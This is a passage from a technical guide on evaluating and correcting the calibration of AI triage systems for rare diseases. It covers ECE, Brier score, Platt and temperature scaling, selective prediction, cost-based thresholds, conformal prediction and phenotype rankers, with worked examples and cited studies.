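Here *n*ᵇ is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *N* is the total. In the example, all the patients fall in the bin from 80% to 90%, so the ECE is 0.03. Narrower bins would separate the two groups without changing the result, because a gap of 0.60 for 5% of the patients still contributes only 0.03. Wide bins can hide even this gap, because underconfidence on common cases can offset overconfidence on rare ones. If the system were right for 88% of the common cases, the two errors would almost cancel and the ECE would be close to zero. ECE also ignores discrimination, so a system that gave every patient a confidence of 81.75% would have a perfect score.

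A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points below the line indicate overconfidence. The diagram shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident and at which confidence levels, but a bin with four patients looks the same as one with 400. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, therefore drew only bins with at least ten answers. They tested four open-weight models on 1,552 questions from the Spanish exam for specialist training. Most answers fell in the top bin. In all but one of the bins below 90% confidence, fewer than half the answers were right, so a doctor would be wrong to treat an answer given with 80% confidence by one of these models as fairly sure.

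The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A wrong answer scores 0.64 at 80% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so it is harder to game than ECE, but a single value doesn't show which of the two is poor. Pooling all cases can also hide poor results on rare diseases. The rare cases score a poor 0.520 but add only 0.026 to the total. Papers use two versions of the score. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues added up the squared differences over all four options of a question, which gives a scale from 0 to 2, so their scores of 0.36 to 0.65 are not comparable with scores from the simpler version.

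AUROC measures discrimination, so it would stay the same if the system subtracted 40 points from every confidence value. In the example, AUROC is 0.60 for all patients together, but confidence is useless within each group because every answer in the group has the same value. The 0.60 comes entirely from the slightly lower confidence on rare diseases. A pooled AUROC above chance therefore doesn't show that confidence can separate right from wrong answers among the rare cases.

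A model's ECE can also improve while its AUROC barely changes. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a version with extra medical training. The medical version was 4.7 points less confident and 2.3 points less accurate, so its ECE was lower by 0.026, but its AUROC was practically unchanged. A hospital that compared only the ECEs might conclude that the medical version's confidence scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, when they were just lower overall.

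The rate of high-confidence errors is the easiest measure to connect with harm to patients. Testers choose a confidence level and count the wrong answers at or above it. In the example, 40 of the 50 patients with rare diseases get a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence. But the result depends heavily on the level. Raising it to 85% would cut that count to zero without making anyone safer. Testers should fix the level in advance and state what they divided by, because some papers report confident errors as a share of all answers and others as a share of all errors.

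### Reporting on 50 patients

Chance alone can make a calibrated system look badly calibrated when a group is small. If 50 patients are split evenly into ten bins, accuracy in a bin at 60% confidence will differ from 60% by about 17 points on average, even if the system is perfectly calibrated. With 25 patients in the bin, the average difference falls to about 8 points. For a group of 50, using two bins or simply comparing average confidence with accuracy is more informative than using the usual ten bins.

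Every percentage also needs its count and an interval. For 10 right answers out of 50, a standard 95% interval for accuracy is 11% to 33%. That calculation treats the patients as independent, but errors cluster by disease. Resampling by disease takes this into account:

1. List the diseases in the group.
2. Draw the same number of diseases at random, allowing repeats, and include all the patients with each disease drawn.
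3. Calculate the accuracy, the calibration gap or any other measure on this new set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose the 50 patients have ten diseases, with five patients each, and the system always recognises two of the diseases and never the other eight. Resampling by disease then gives an interval of 0% to 50%, more than twice as wide as the standard one. The system still appears overconfident, because its 80% confidence is well above the top of the interval.

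Real data can show a larger difference between resampling by disease and treating patients as independent. Jiang and colleagues recalculated their phenotype ranker's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases, handling tied scores more carefully, and got 24.4%. Resampling by disease gave an interval of 17.1% to 33.0%. Treating the roughly 4,780 patients as independent would have given an interval of about 23% to 26%.

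### A failure in nine trials

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) found a possible failure confined to some cases, despite reassuring averages. The study did not involve rare diseases. It tested whether GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, could tell Alzheimer-type decline from cognitive problems caused by depression in invented patients. The 45 cases varied in the strength of the evidence and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. The model answered each case under three prompts.

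In the 108 trials that had a correct answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time but its confidence averaged 78.4%, so it was underconfident by about 15 points. Its ECE was 0.151, equal to this gap, which is possible only if practically no bin was overconfident. Its AUROC was good, at 0.876.

The model was overconfident when moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline conflicted with signs of depression. Its average confidence was 73%, but it was right in 4 of 9 trials (44%). Missing information lowered its confidence by about 5 points, but conflicting information had no significant effect. That could matter for rare diseases, whose symptoms often only partly fit a common diagnosis. A correction based on the overall results would have raised the model's confidence and made its overconfidence in these trials worse.

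However, the nine trials are only three cases with three prompts each. Even if all nine were independent, the 95% interval for accuracy would run from about 19% to 73%, which reaches the model's stated confidence. This was also the worst of twelve combinations, and the worst of twelve small groups will often look bad by chance. The study illustrates well how averages can hide a failure, but it is weak evidence that this particular failure is real. Nazzal also ran GPT-5.5, which made no errors in the 108 trials. Its AUROC was undefined because there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones, so testing strong models will require harder cases.

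### Penalties for confident errors

Some tests score a model's confidence along with its answer. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from Ashoka University in India. A model reads an image, names a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4. A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong. Answering "I don't know" scores zero.

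On a test of 200 difficult radiology cases, radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 16 models, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was right most often but did not have the highest score. According to The Decoder, open-weight and medically trained models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. These scores don't estimate performance on rare diseases or in triage.

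Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues presented the first version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), with 50 cases, in September 2025. That November, their *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported 51% accuracy on it for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. These figures don't measure how confident the model was in its wrong answers.

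The lab has announced a full paper on RadLE 2.0. The exact points for each confidence level matter because equal gains and losses can reward exaggerated confidence. If an answer at some confidence level earns *w* points when right and loses *w* when wrong, and has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *w*(2*p* − 1). This score rises with *w* whenever *p* is above 50%, so a model that is 55% likely to be right should claim the highest confidence. The Brier score avoids this problem because its expected value, *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², is lowest, and therefore best, when the stated confidence *c* equals *p*.

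A penalty can also be too small to make abstaining worthwhile. The Spanish exam gives 3 points for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one, so answering breaks even at a 25% chance of being right, using the calculation in Kalai and colleagues' scoring proposal. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues estimated each model's chance of being right from its record on other years' exams. Even the least confident tenth of answers had been right 29% to 47% of the time, so the study's rule for abstaining never left a question blank. The exam therefore could not show whether a model recognises its errors.

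Even this mild penalty matters for rare diseases because they are so hard to diagnose. In the invented example, answering a rare case would score an average of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 points, so abstaining would be better. A hospital should set the penalty according to the harm a wrong diagnosis does. If it considers a confident wrong diagnosis 19 times as bad as a right one is good, answering breaks even at a 95% chance of being right.

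### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Testers can sometimes correct confidence without changing the model. Platt scaling learns the correction from past cases with known answers:

1. Set aside labelled cases that will not be part of the final test. For each, record the stated confidence *c* and whether the answer was right.
2. Convert the confidence to a logit, ℓ = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)). A confidence of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.20, and 10% becomes −2.20. A stated 100% has no finite logit, so testers must first replace it with a slightly lower value.
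3. Find the two numbers *A* and *B* for which the corrected confidence, 1 / (1 + e^−(*A*ℓ + *B*)), best fits the outcomes. The usual criterion is cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors heavily.
4. Apply the same *A* and *B* to new cases.

If the fit gives *A* = 0.8 and *B* = −0.6, for example, a stated 90% becomes 76%.

Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, the temperature *T*. It suits models that give a probability for every option:

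1. Take the raw score the model computed for each option before converting the scores to probabilities.
2. Divide every score by *T*, and convert the results to probabilities that add up to 100%.
3. Choose the *T* that best fits the outcomes of the labelled cases, again by cross-entropy.
4. Use that *T* for new cases. A value above 1 lowers the top option's probability, and a value below 1 raises it.

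Suppose a system gives the woman with the tight throat a 90% probability of an allergic reaction, 7% of drug-induced swelling and 3% of an insect sting. With *T* = 2, these become 68%, 19% and 12%. The system is less confident, but an allergic reaction is still its top answer, and hereditary angioedema still has no probability because it was not on the list.

Testers can also apply a temperature to a single stated confidence by dividing its logit by *T*. This is Platt scaling with *A* = 1/*T* and *B* = 0, and it can't move a value from above 50% to below it. It therefore doesn't suit the 32B model of Jiang and colleagues, which was right on about 4% of ultra-rare diseases but had an average confidence of perhaps 77%. Platt scaling with a nonzero *B* could lower the model's confidence below 50%, if testers fitted it on ultra-rare cases.

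### Why a pooled correction misses the rare cases

In practice, most of the labelled cases will be common diseases. Suppose the confidence values in the earlier example vary from patient to patient, so that the two groups overlap, and 200 answers have a confidence of exactly 80%. Of these, 190 are for common diseases, with 152 right (80%), and 10 are for rare diseases, with 2 right (20%). A correction that uses only the stated confidence must give all 200 answers the same new value, and the best value is their overall accuracy of 77% (154 of 200). This lowers the confidence of the rare-disease answers by 3 points, although a 60-point reduction is needed to match their accuracy.

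Adding more rare cases to the labelled set doesn't solve this. If half of the 200 cases were rare, the best single value would be 50%, which is too low for common diseases and still much too high for rare ones. The correction would also be wrong for any clinic with a different mix of patients.

Applying separate corrections to common and rare diseases requires knowing the diagnosis, so it would work on a test set but not at triage. Choosing the correction by the disease the system names would fail in the most dangerous case, when the system confidently gives a common diagnosis to a patient with a rare disease. It may be better to base the correction on both the stated confidence and information available at triage, such as a failed treatment or a family history. A hospital would have to test on its own rare cases whether this helps.

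A further problem is that any clinic will eventually see diseases missing from the labelled cases. Jiang and colleagues tested a related method, which uses labelled cases to set a confidence threshold that should keep the error rate below a promised limit. The error rate exceeded the limit in 13% to 23% of splits when they split the patients at random, and in 11% to 44% when the test contained only diseases absent from the labelled cases.

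Rescaling also cannot improve a poor ranking. As long as *A* is positive, Platt scaling preserves the order of the cases, so the AUROC and the patients in the most confident tenth stay the same. Rescaling can therefore help when a model ranks cases well but its confidence values are too high or too low, as with the 32B model's stated confidence on ultra-rare diseases. It can do nothing useful for the smallest models, whose ranking was close to chance.

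Temperature scaling over a whole list of options keeps the order of the options for each patient, but it can change how patients rank by confidence, because the top option's probability depends on the scores of all the other options. The effect was large for the phenotype ranker of Jiang and colleagues, which scores 8,553 diseases. In the tenth of ultra-rare cases where the ranker was most confident, its accuracy ranged from 34.9% to 80.3%, depending on the temperature. They found the best temperature after seeing the results, so a new hospital should not expect to reach 80.3%.

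### ConfTriage

*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) combines these steps in a system that judges whether small growths in the lung (nodules) are malignant. A program turns radiologists' ratings of a nodule's size, position, shape and texture into a sentence. A language model reads the sentence and states a probability of malignancy, which Platt scaling corrects. If the corrected probability is below 22% or above 78%, the system accepts the language model's answer. Otherwise it passes the scan to a separate program trained on images.

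The test used 955 nodules, 528 of them malignant. The researchers divided the patients into five groups and always tested the correction on a different group from the one they used to fit it.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Cases the language model decides | F1 of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.085 | 0.124 | 65.5% | 87.8% |
| After Platt scaling | 0.042 | 0.123 | 76.5% | 88.2% |

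The correction halved the ECE but hardly changed the Brier score, which suggests that the practical benefit was small. The rise in the share of cases the language model decided also depends partly on the cut-offs. The researchers used 22% and 78% for both the corrected and uncorrected values, and different cut-offs for the uncorrected values might have given a similar share. Passing on the doubtful cases does seem to have helped, since the whole system was right on 86.9% of nodules, compared with 85.1% for the image program alone and 83.0% for the best language model alone.

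Islam and colleagues tested a much easier problem than rare-disease triage. Their task had only two possible answers, both common in the data, and they reported no separate results for unusual kinds of nodule. The correct labels came from radiologists' opinions, not from tissue samples, and the researchers left out nodules that the radiologists found ambiguous. The input also required a radiologist to have already examined the scan. Doubtful cases went to another program, so the study did not test how well clinicians would handle them.

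The paper also gives an upper limit for the system's true error rate, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*))

With *n* = 191 nodules in each test group and δ = 5%, the added margin is 8.9 percentage points, which raises the average measured error of 13.1% to a limit of about 22%. The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that the cut-offs were chosen without looking at the test data. Both assumptions may not hold here, because some patients had several nodules and the paper describes the choice of cut-offs in two ways, one of which uses predictions on the test cases.

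In the invented example, the margin of error for the 50 patients with rare diseases would be 17 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 600 such patients, and more if many of them had the same disease.

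## Deciding which answers the system may give alone

A hospital can let a triage system answer alone in the cases where it is most confident and send the rest to a clinician. Researchers call this selective prediction. It works only if the system produces enough right answers and its confidence value can be used to distinguish them from wrong ones. On ultra-rare diseases, many models produce too few right answers for any confidence value to help.

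### Accuracy against coverage

Testers can show the trade-off as a curve:

1. Run the system on labelled cases and sort its answers from most to least confident.
2. Take the most confident 1% of answers, then the most confident 2%, and so on up to all of them. These percentages are the coverage.
3. Calculate the accuracy of each group (its selective accuracy) and plot it against coverage.

Suppose a system is right for 40 of 100 patients. If 18 of its 20 most confident answers are right, selective accuracy is 90% at 20% coverage. If 15 of the next 30 are right, selective accuracy falls to 66% at 50% coverage. At full coverage it is 40%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, selective accuracy would be expected to stay at 40% at every level of coverage.

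Accuracy on ultra-rare diseases can fall quickly as coverage rises. When Jiang and colleagues combined language models with a phenotype ranker, the combinations were right for 74% to 83% of patients at 10% coverage but only 50% to 57% at 25%.

The curve may lack some points because a threshold can't separate answers with the same stated confidence. Llama-3.1-8B gave its highest stated confidence to 92% of ultra-rare cases, so no threshold could select a smaller group, and only 5% of those answers were right. Testers who report a result at 10% coverage should therefore explain how they handled ties.

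A clinic also can't set coverage for ultra-rare diseases separately, because it doesn't yet know who has one. When Jiang and colleagues set the threshold on ultra-rare cases alone, their ranker was right for 81% of the patients it answered. With one threshold for everybody, it was right for 71% of those it answered (interval 59% to 80%).

Overall coverage can hide groups of patients for whom the system never gives an answer. The ranker was confident enough to answer for none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, compared with 24.6% of those with more than fifteen. Its top-ranked answer was still right for 19.4% of the patients with short records, not much below the 24.0% for those with eight to eleven findings. Short records are normal at triage, so a rule that looks good on published cases might send almost every new patient to a clinician.

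### Confidence can't create right answers

Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right disease first in 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, the best result among the eight small models. At that rate, it would be right for 46 of 1,000 such patients. If the hospital let it answer alone for 100 of them, a perfect confidence value would, at best, select all 46 patients it got right. Selective accuracy would then be 46%, and the other 54 patients would get a wrong answer.

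The general rule follows from counting. Let *p* be the system's accuracy on all *N* patients and *c* its coverage. The system answers *cN* patients. The number of right answers among them can't exceed *cN*, and it can't exceed *pN*, the number of right answers that exist. Dividing both limits by *cN* gives

selective accuracy ≤ min(1, *p* / *c*)

A system can reach a target accuracy *t* at coverage *c* only if *p*, the share of all patients it gets right, is at least *t* × *c*. For 50% accuracy at 10% coverage, it must be right for at least 5% of all patients. Neither recalibration nor a better confidence value can remove this limit. If *p* is too low, the hospital needs a more accurate system, a longer list of candidates or a lower target.

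The table gives the highest selective accuracy each model could reach on ultra-rare diseases at 10% coverage, calculated from Jiang and colleagues' results.

| Model | If the first answer must be right | If any of five answers may be right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42% | 81% |
| BioMistral-7B | 24% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 38% |
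| Mistral-7B | 16% | 67% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 14% | 22% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 7% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4, all three configurations | 100% | 100% |

None of the eight small models can reach a target of 50% with its first answer. Two of the five medical models can, Baichuan-M2-32B (limit 76%) and OpenBioLLM-70B (limit 67%). All three DeepSeek-V4 configurations can too. No small or medical model can reach a target of 80%.

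If success means that the right disease appears anywhere in the top five, four of the small models are no longer ruled out. BioMistral gains almost nothing from this definition because it named only one disease in 90% of cases. The definition is appropriate if the screen shows a doctor all five names, but not if it shows a nurse only "treat as allergy".

Passing the test does not show that a model's confidence can pick out its right answers. At 2% to 3% coverage, the limit for Llama-3.1-8B is 100%, because it had 46 right answers and only 20 to 30 are selected. But the answers selected by its own confidence were right only about 11% of the time. The three DeepSeek-V4 configurations reached the 50% target at 10% coverage, with 69% to 79%, when Jiang and colleagues broke ties in the models' favour, but only one of them did when ties were broken at random.

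The limit matters much less for easier decisions. In the referral study by Song and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 chose an acceptable specialty in 71.4% of cases, so the limit would allow any accuracy target if the model answered for only 10% of patients. If a hospital wanted 90% of referrals to be right, the model could answer for at most 79% of patients (71.4 / 90). A hospital should therefore calculate the limit separately for urgency, specialty and suspicion of a rare disease.

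### Setting the threshold from costs

The feasibility limit rules out some targets. The choice among the rest depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to refer someone needlessly.

Suppose a system estimates the probability *p* that a patient has a rare disease. Let *M* be the cost of missing it and *R* the cost of a needless referral, in any common unit of harm. Not referring the patient has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and referring has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*. Referral is the better choice when

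*p* > *R* / (*M* + *R*)

If a missed case is five times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The threshold falls to about 9% at ten times as bad and about 2% at fifty times.

These thresholds apply to the probability of the dangerous disease, not to confidence in the leading diagnosis. A system might give the woman with the tight throat a 90% chance of an allergic reaction and a 10% chance of hereditary angioedema. If missing hereditary angioedema is ten times as bad as a needless test, she should be tested. A hospital that accepted every diagnosis with at least 90% confidence would not test her.

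*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) adds the cost of having a person review the case. Suppose a missed case costs 50, a needless referral 5 and a review 1. If the reviewer is always right, the system should decide against referral without review only when *p* is below 2% (1/50), and should refer without review only when *p* is above 80% (1 − 1/5). All other patients go to the reviewer.

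Reviewers also make mistakes, particularly about rare diseases. If a reviewer misses the disease in 10% of patients who have it and refers 10% of those who don't, the expected loss from a review is 1 + 0.1 × (50*p* + 5(1 − *p*)), and the range of *p* in which a review is worthwhile shrinks to about 3% to 37%. Above 37%, referring the patient directly has a lower expected loss than a review, which may miss the disease.

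By the same reasoning, the burden of a review should be no greater than the harm that deferral prevents, divided by the number of patients deferred. If deferring 200 patients prevents four missed cases at 50 units of harm each and twenty needless referrals at 5 units each, it prevents 4 × 50 + 20 × 5 = 300 units, so the limit is 300 / 200 = 1.5 units per review.

Different hospitals need different penalties for triage errors. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, therefore scores the same models under several sets of penalties. One set, for areas with plenty of referral places, gives a penalty of 50 for treating an emergency patient locally, while another, for areas where large hospitals are nearly full, gives a penalty of 8 for sending a patient there urgently without need.

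A language model's decisions also imply a cost ratio, even when nobody has stated one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) estimated this ratio using the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency and for a triage decision in separate requests, then calculated the ratio that best explained its decisions. The ratios varied widely between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model.

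Stating the ratio of harms in the prompt can help. When the prompt set the harm of a missed emergency at five or ten times that of a needless referral, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. A lower threshold for referral would normally add some needless referrals, so the instruction may also have made the model's decisions more consistent. The clear emergencies in this test were all versions of four vignettes, none about a rare disease.

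GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, as did the DeepSeek models with reasoning on. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their decisions with reasoning off, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed theirs in the right direction but by less than the ratios required. A hospital can ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary software apply the threshold, so that the decision doesn't depend on the model following the ratio.

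The formula works only if the probability is calibrated. If a system gives a 1% probability to every patient in a group where 10% have the disease, a 2% threshold misses every case in that group. Testers can instead try many thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost, but that threshold may do worse on new cases. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) studied this problem with five models that answer questions about medical images. They chose thresholds that kept the error rate among accepted answers to at most 20% on labelled questions. On new questions, the error rate exceeded 20% in 14 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and confidence method. When they instead accepted every answer with at least 80% confidence, the error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of 28 combinations.

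### Conformal prediction from the beginning

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Instead of one diagnosis, the system gives a list, and the guarantee is that the list will contain the right diagnosis at some chosen rate, such as 90%. The usual version works as follows:

1. Set aside a calibration set, a group of patients with known diagnoses whom nobody used to train the system.
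2. For each of these patients, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the system gave to the right diagnosis. A high score means that the right diagnosis looked unlikely.
3. Sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% guarantee, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration patients, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the system gives the woman with the tight throat a 70% chance of an allergic reaction, 20% of hereditary angioedema and 10% of drug-induced swelling, her list contains the first two.

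The guarantee is based on ranking the scores. If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 others, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a poor model, though its lists will be long.

Calibration assumes that new cases resemble the old ones closely enough that nobody could tell which patient came last, a property statisticians call exchangeability. The assumption fails if the hospital calibrates the system on published case reports and then uses it on nurses' notes.

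In papers on conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of lists that contain the right answer. "Inclusion rate" is a clearer name, because "coverage" can also mean the share of patients the system answers.

Singh and colleagues use the list for selective prediction. If the list has exactly one entry, the system answers alone, and if it has several or none, the case goes to a person. The answers given alone can be right less often than the inclusion rate suggests. Suppose 50 of 100 patients get a list with one diagnosis, and 10 of those diagnoses are wrong. The other 50 get long lists that all contain the right diagnosis. The inclusion rate is 90%, but only 80% of the answers given alone are right.

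The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital uses only one. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on images of nine kinds of tissue. When each calibration set had only 10 cases, 19% of the sets gave an inclusion rate below 85%. With 200 cases per set, this shortfall disappeared.

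### A guarantee for the average patient or for each disease

The ordinary guarantee holds on average across all patients. Among 950 patients with common diseases and 50 with rare ones, a system could include the right diagnosis for 900 of the common cases and none of the rare ones and still reach 90%. Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction on 15 datasets, including card fraud, machine failures and medical records, and found that the inclusion rate for the rare class fell below 1% in the worst cases.

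The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class, which gives every class its own guarantee. In tests on datasets with only two classes, this raised the rare class's inclusion rate by an average of 61.7 percentage points, but none of the tests used a language model. The result is relevant to deciding whether a patient has any rare disease, because all rare diseases can then share one threshold. A guarantee for that group would still be an average over many diseases, so the system could meet it and still miss some of those diseases every time.

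Separate thresholds for individual diseases need more cases than usually exist. For a 90% guarantee, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1) among the ranked scores of the *n* patients with that disease. With fewer than nine patients, that position is past the last score, so the threshold is infinite and the disease goes on every patient's list. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 patients with each disease. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) warns that even above these minimums, thresholds based on few cases are noisy and often make the lists far too long.

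Plant species, like diseases, include a few common ones and many rare ones. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) tested several methods on photographs of 1,081 plant species, with a 90% coverage target.

| Method | Average length of the list | Species included at most half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, with scores adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |
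| A separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |

The adjusted method divides each species' probability by that species' frequency in the training data, so a rare species can be listed at a lower probability than a common one. This more than halves the number of neglected species and adds about one name to each list. However, the formal guarantee still holds only on average across photographs.

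Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, guarantee average coverage across species, either counting every species equally or giving rare ones more weight. On 330 of the plant species, with a 95% target, their lists averaged 4.4 names, compared with 263 for lists with separate thresholds. This seems the most promising of the recent methods for rare diseases, but coverage can still be low for some species if it is high enough for others. The researchers also left out the species with the fewest photographs, and the image program had learned the remaining species from labelled photographs. A language model that ranks an ultra-rare disease first in 4% of cases would need much longer lists.

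### Diseases missing from the calibration set

Any clinic will eventually see a disease that none of its calibration patients had. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show that if a system can list only the classes in its labelled data, the chance that its list includes the right answer can't exceed the chance that the next case belongs to one of those classes. In their example, the next case has a 50% chance of belonging to a new class, so lists meant to include the right answer 90% of the time do so at most half the time.

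A hospital can use the Good–Turing method to estimate the chance that the next patient has a disease absent from its calibration set. If 30 of the 200 patients in the set have a disease that nobody else in it has, that chance is about 30/200, or 15%. A list limited to the diseases in the set would then include the right one for at most about 85% of patients.

Xie and colleagues solve this by adding a "joker" to the list, which stands for any class not seen before. The method adds the joker when a test can't rule out that the new case belongs to an unseen class. This restores the guarantee for the average case. In triage, a joker would mean that the patient may have a disease the system has no example of, which is a good reason to involve a clinician. The joker doesn't help identify the disease, though, and if it appears on most lists, the system will defer most patients.

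Bhattacharyya and colleagues handle missing classes differently, by letting a hospital reduce their weight in the average after seeing which classes are missing. If these classes carry too much weight, every list must include every class. Reducing their weight makes the lists short again, but only because the guarantee then covers those diseases less, or not at all.

A language model can name diseases that are absent from the calibration set, so the strict limit of Xie and colleagues does not apply to it directly. The threshold can still be wrong, because it was set using other diseases, on which the system's confidence may behave differently. That may be why, when the test diseases were new, the thresholds Jiang and colleagues set led to errors above the guaranteed limit in 11% to 44% of splits, although a guarantee with 90% certainty should fail in at most 10%.

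### How many patients a promise needs

Testers can use labelled cases to certify a threshold for when a system may answer alone. A certified threshold keeps the error rate among those answers below a set limit with, for example, 90% certainty. Jiang and colleagues calculated how many cases this would take for their ranker on ultra-rare diseases if it answered one patient in ten. Certifying 80% accuracy would require about 2,660 answered cases, and so about 26,600 patients, but the entire Phenopacket Store has only 4,780 ultra-rare cases.

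So many cases are needed because the ranker was right in about 81% of the cases it answered, and distinguishing 81% from the promised 80% takes thousands of cases. Certifying 70% accuracy would take about 50 answered cases, and 60% about 20. A hospital could collect that many, but it could then promise only that no more than three or four in ten confident answers, respectively, are wrong.

Even these numbers are too low, because they treat patients as independent. In Jiang and colleagues' data, cases clustered by disease, so each provided only about a third as much information as an independent case. If the answered cases cluster as strongly, certifying 80% would take nearly 80,000 patients.

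Khanmohammadi and colleagues show that ignoring such dependence can let the error rate exceed the chosen limit. Five models answered each of their questions, so the five answers were related. With one confidence method, treating every answer as independent seemed to certify 26.9% of answers at a 20% error limit, but the error rate on new questions was 20.9%. Treating each question as one unit certified only 6.0% of answers, and the error rate stayed within the limit. Several questions also concerned the same image, and treating each image as one unit certified no answers. For rare diseases, the corresponding unit is the disease.

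The study also suggests that when labels are scarce, using some to retrain the confidence probe can work better than using them all to set the threshold. For one probe, using all 1,000 labelled questions to set the threshold certified 6.8% of answers, while using half to retrain the probe on medical questions and half to set the threshold certified 37.6%. But with 500 labels, retraining reduced the share of answers certified for one model from 48.7% to 5.1%, because its confidence was already good and too few labels remained for the threshold. No method certified any answers at a 5% error limit.

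For ultra-rare diseases, a hospital will usually have a threshold that worked on past cases, without a guarantee for new ones. It can still test the threshold rigorously by setting it on one group of diseases, measuring the error rate on patients with different diseases, and repeating this with many splits of the diseases. It should report how often the error rate exceeds the limit, and by how much in the worst splits, because the next patient may have a disease that the system handles as badly as the ones in those splits.

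## Checking the answer with a second system

A hospital can check a language model's answer by running a second system on the same patient and comparing the results, rather than relying on the model's own confidence. The second system can be a phenotype ranker, another language model, or a program that calculates probabilities from a table of diseases and symptoms. The check is useful only if the two systems tend to make different mistakes.

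### How a phenotype ranker scores a patient

A phenotype ranker matches a patient's findings to disease profiles, giving more weight to findings that fewer diseases cause. The usual weight is the finding's information content, −ln *f*, where *f* is the share of diseases whose profiles include it.

Suppose a ranker has profiles of 10,000 diseases and receives three findings for the woman with the tight throat. The table compares her findings with simplified profiles of hereditary angioedema and an invented disease B.

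| Finding | Diseases with this finding | Weight | Hereditary angioedema | Disease B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angioedema | 20 | 6.2 | 6.2 | – |
| Hoarseness | 200 | 3.9 | – | 3.9 |
| Abdominal pain | 2,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Score | | | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Each disease matches two findings, so a simple count would tie them. The weights put hereditary angioedema first because angioedema is more distinctive than hoarseness. Phenotype terms also form a hierarchy, so a ranker can match "absence seizure" in a patient's record with "seizure" in a disease profile.

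Jiang and colleagues built a ranker that scores inherited diseases in this way. A ranker of this kind would return a genetic disease even for a patient having an ordinary allergic reaction to peanuts, which is not an inherited disease. It can help with choosing among rare genetic diseases, but it can't be used to determine whether the patient has one.

### The top-two margin

A ranker's top score depends heavily on how much the staff wrote down, which makes it an unreliable measure of confidence. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the number and distinctiveness of the findings explained 92% of the variation in the top score. A patient with fifteen common findings might score 30.0 for one disease and 29.8 for the next. That top score is almost four times the woman's, yet the ranker has barely separated the two diseases.

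The top-two margin is the difference between the scores of the first and second candidates. It helps if each score consists of a part *b*, shared by all candidates for that patient, and a part *r*, specific to each candidate:

score of candidate *i* = *b* + *r*ᵢ

margin = (*b* + *r*₁) − (*b* + *r*₂) = *r*₁ − *r*₂

Abdominal pain adds 1.6 to both of the woman's scores, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Her margin is 6.2 − 3.9 = 2.3, which depends only on the findings that distinguish the two diseases. The patient with fifteen findings has a margin of 0.2.

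### Results on ultra-rare diseases

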